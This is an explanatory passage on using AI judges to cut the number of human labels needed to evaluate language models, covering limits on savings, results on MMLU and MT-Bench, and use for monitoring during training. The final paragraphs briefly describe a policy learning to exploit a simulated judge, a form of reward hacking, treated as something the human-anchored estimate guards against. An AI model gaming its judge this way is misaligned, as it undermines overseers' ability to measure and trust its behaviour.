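Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge's verdicts are wrong in 100 cases. At best, the judge catches all 100 wrong answers. Its 100 mistakes are then all correct answers that it rejects, so half of its 200 rejections are wrong. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is 0.44, which makes 100 human labels worth at most 180. A judge that approved every answer would also agree with the truth 90% of the time, but it would add no information.

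Dorner and colleagues tested several judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, which was much weaker. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the gain, but it stayed below a factor of two when Llama 3.1 405B judged a stronger model.

The condition often fails for comparisons between two answers, because the evaluated model's score is then its win rate. That rate may be 60%, and a good judge agrees with people more often than that. Savings can be larger in such cases, but according to the table above, only if agreement exceeds about 85%. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the savings factor stayed below two for all six models.

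A judge can save more labels if judging is easier than the task. For example, checking whether a program passes its tests is much easier than writing it. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit on label savings rises from a factor of two to a factor of four.

### An accurate average is not a training signal

These savings apply only to measuring averages. In the example with 10,000 answers, the 100 human verdicts suggest that the model approves about eight too many answers in every hundred, but they don't show which of its other verdicts are wrong. A policy trained on those verdicts would be rewarded for each answer the model approved, including those people would have rejected. A judge that usually disagreed with people could still be useful for measurement, because the weight λ can be negative, but a policy trained on its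 verdicts would learn to do what people dislike.

For the same reason, the factor-of-two limit doesn't bound the number of labels needed for training. The theorem also assumes randomly chosen labels, while Asghari and colleagues got their tenfold saving partly by choosing informative ones. The correction could in principle help fit a reward model, because the training loss is itself an average over comparisons, but it would correct that average only for answers like the ones people had checked.

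During training, the method is better suited to monitoring. At each check, people could judge 100 random comparisons between the current policy and an earlier one, which would cost $130 at $1.30 each. For a win rate near 50%, this gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Adding verdicts from a simulated judge whose correlation with people is 0.6 reduces the margin to about 8. If the policy learns to exploit the simulated judge, the correlation between its verdicts and people's will fall towards zero, as will the ideal weight on its verdicts. The estimate will then depend almost entirely on the 100 human choices.
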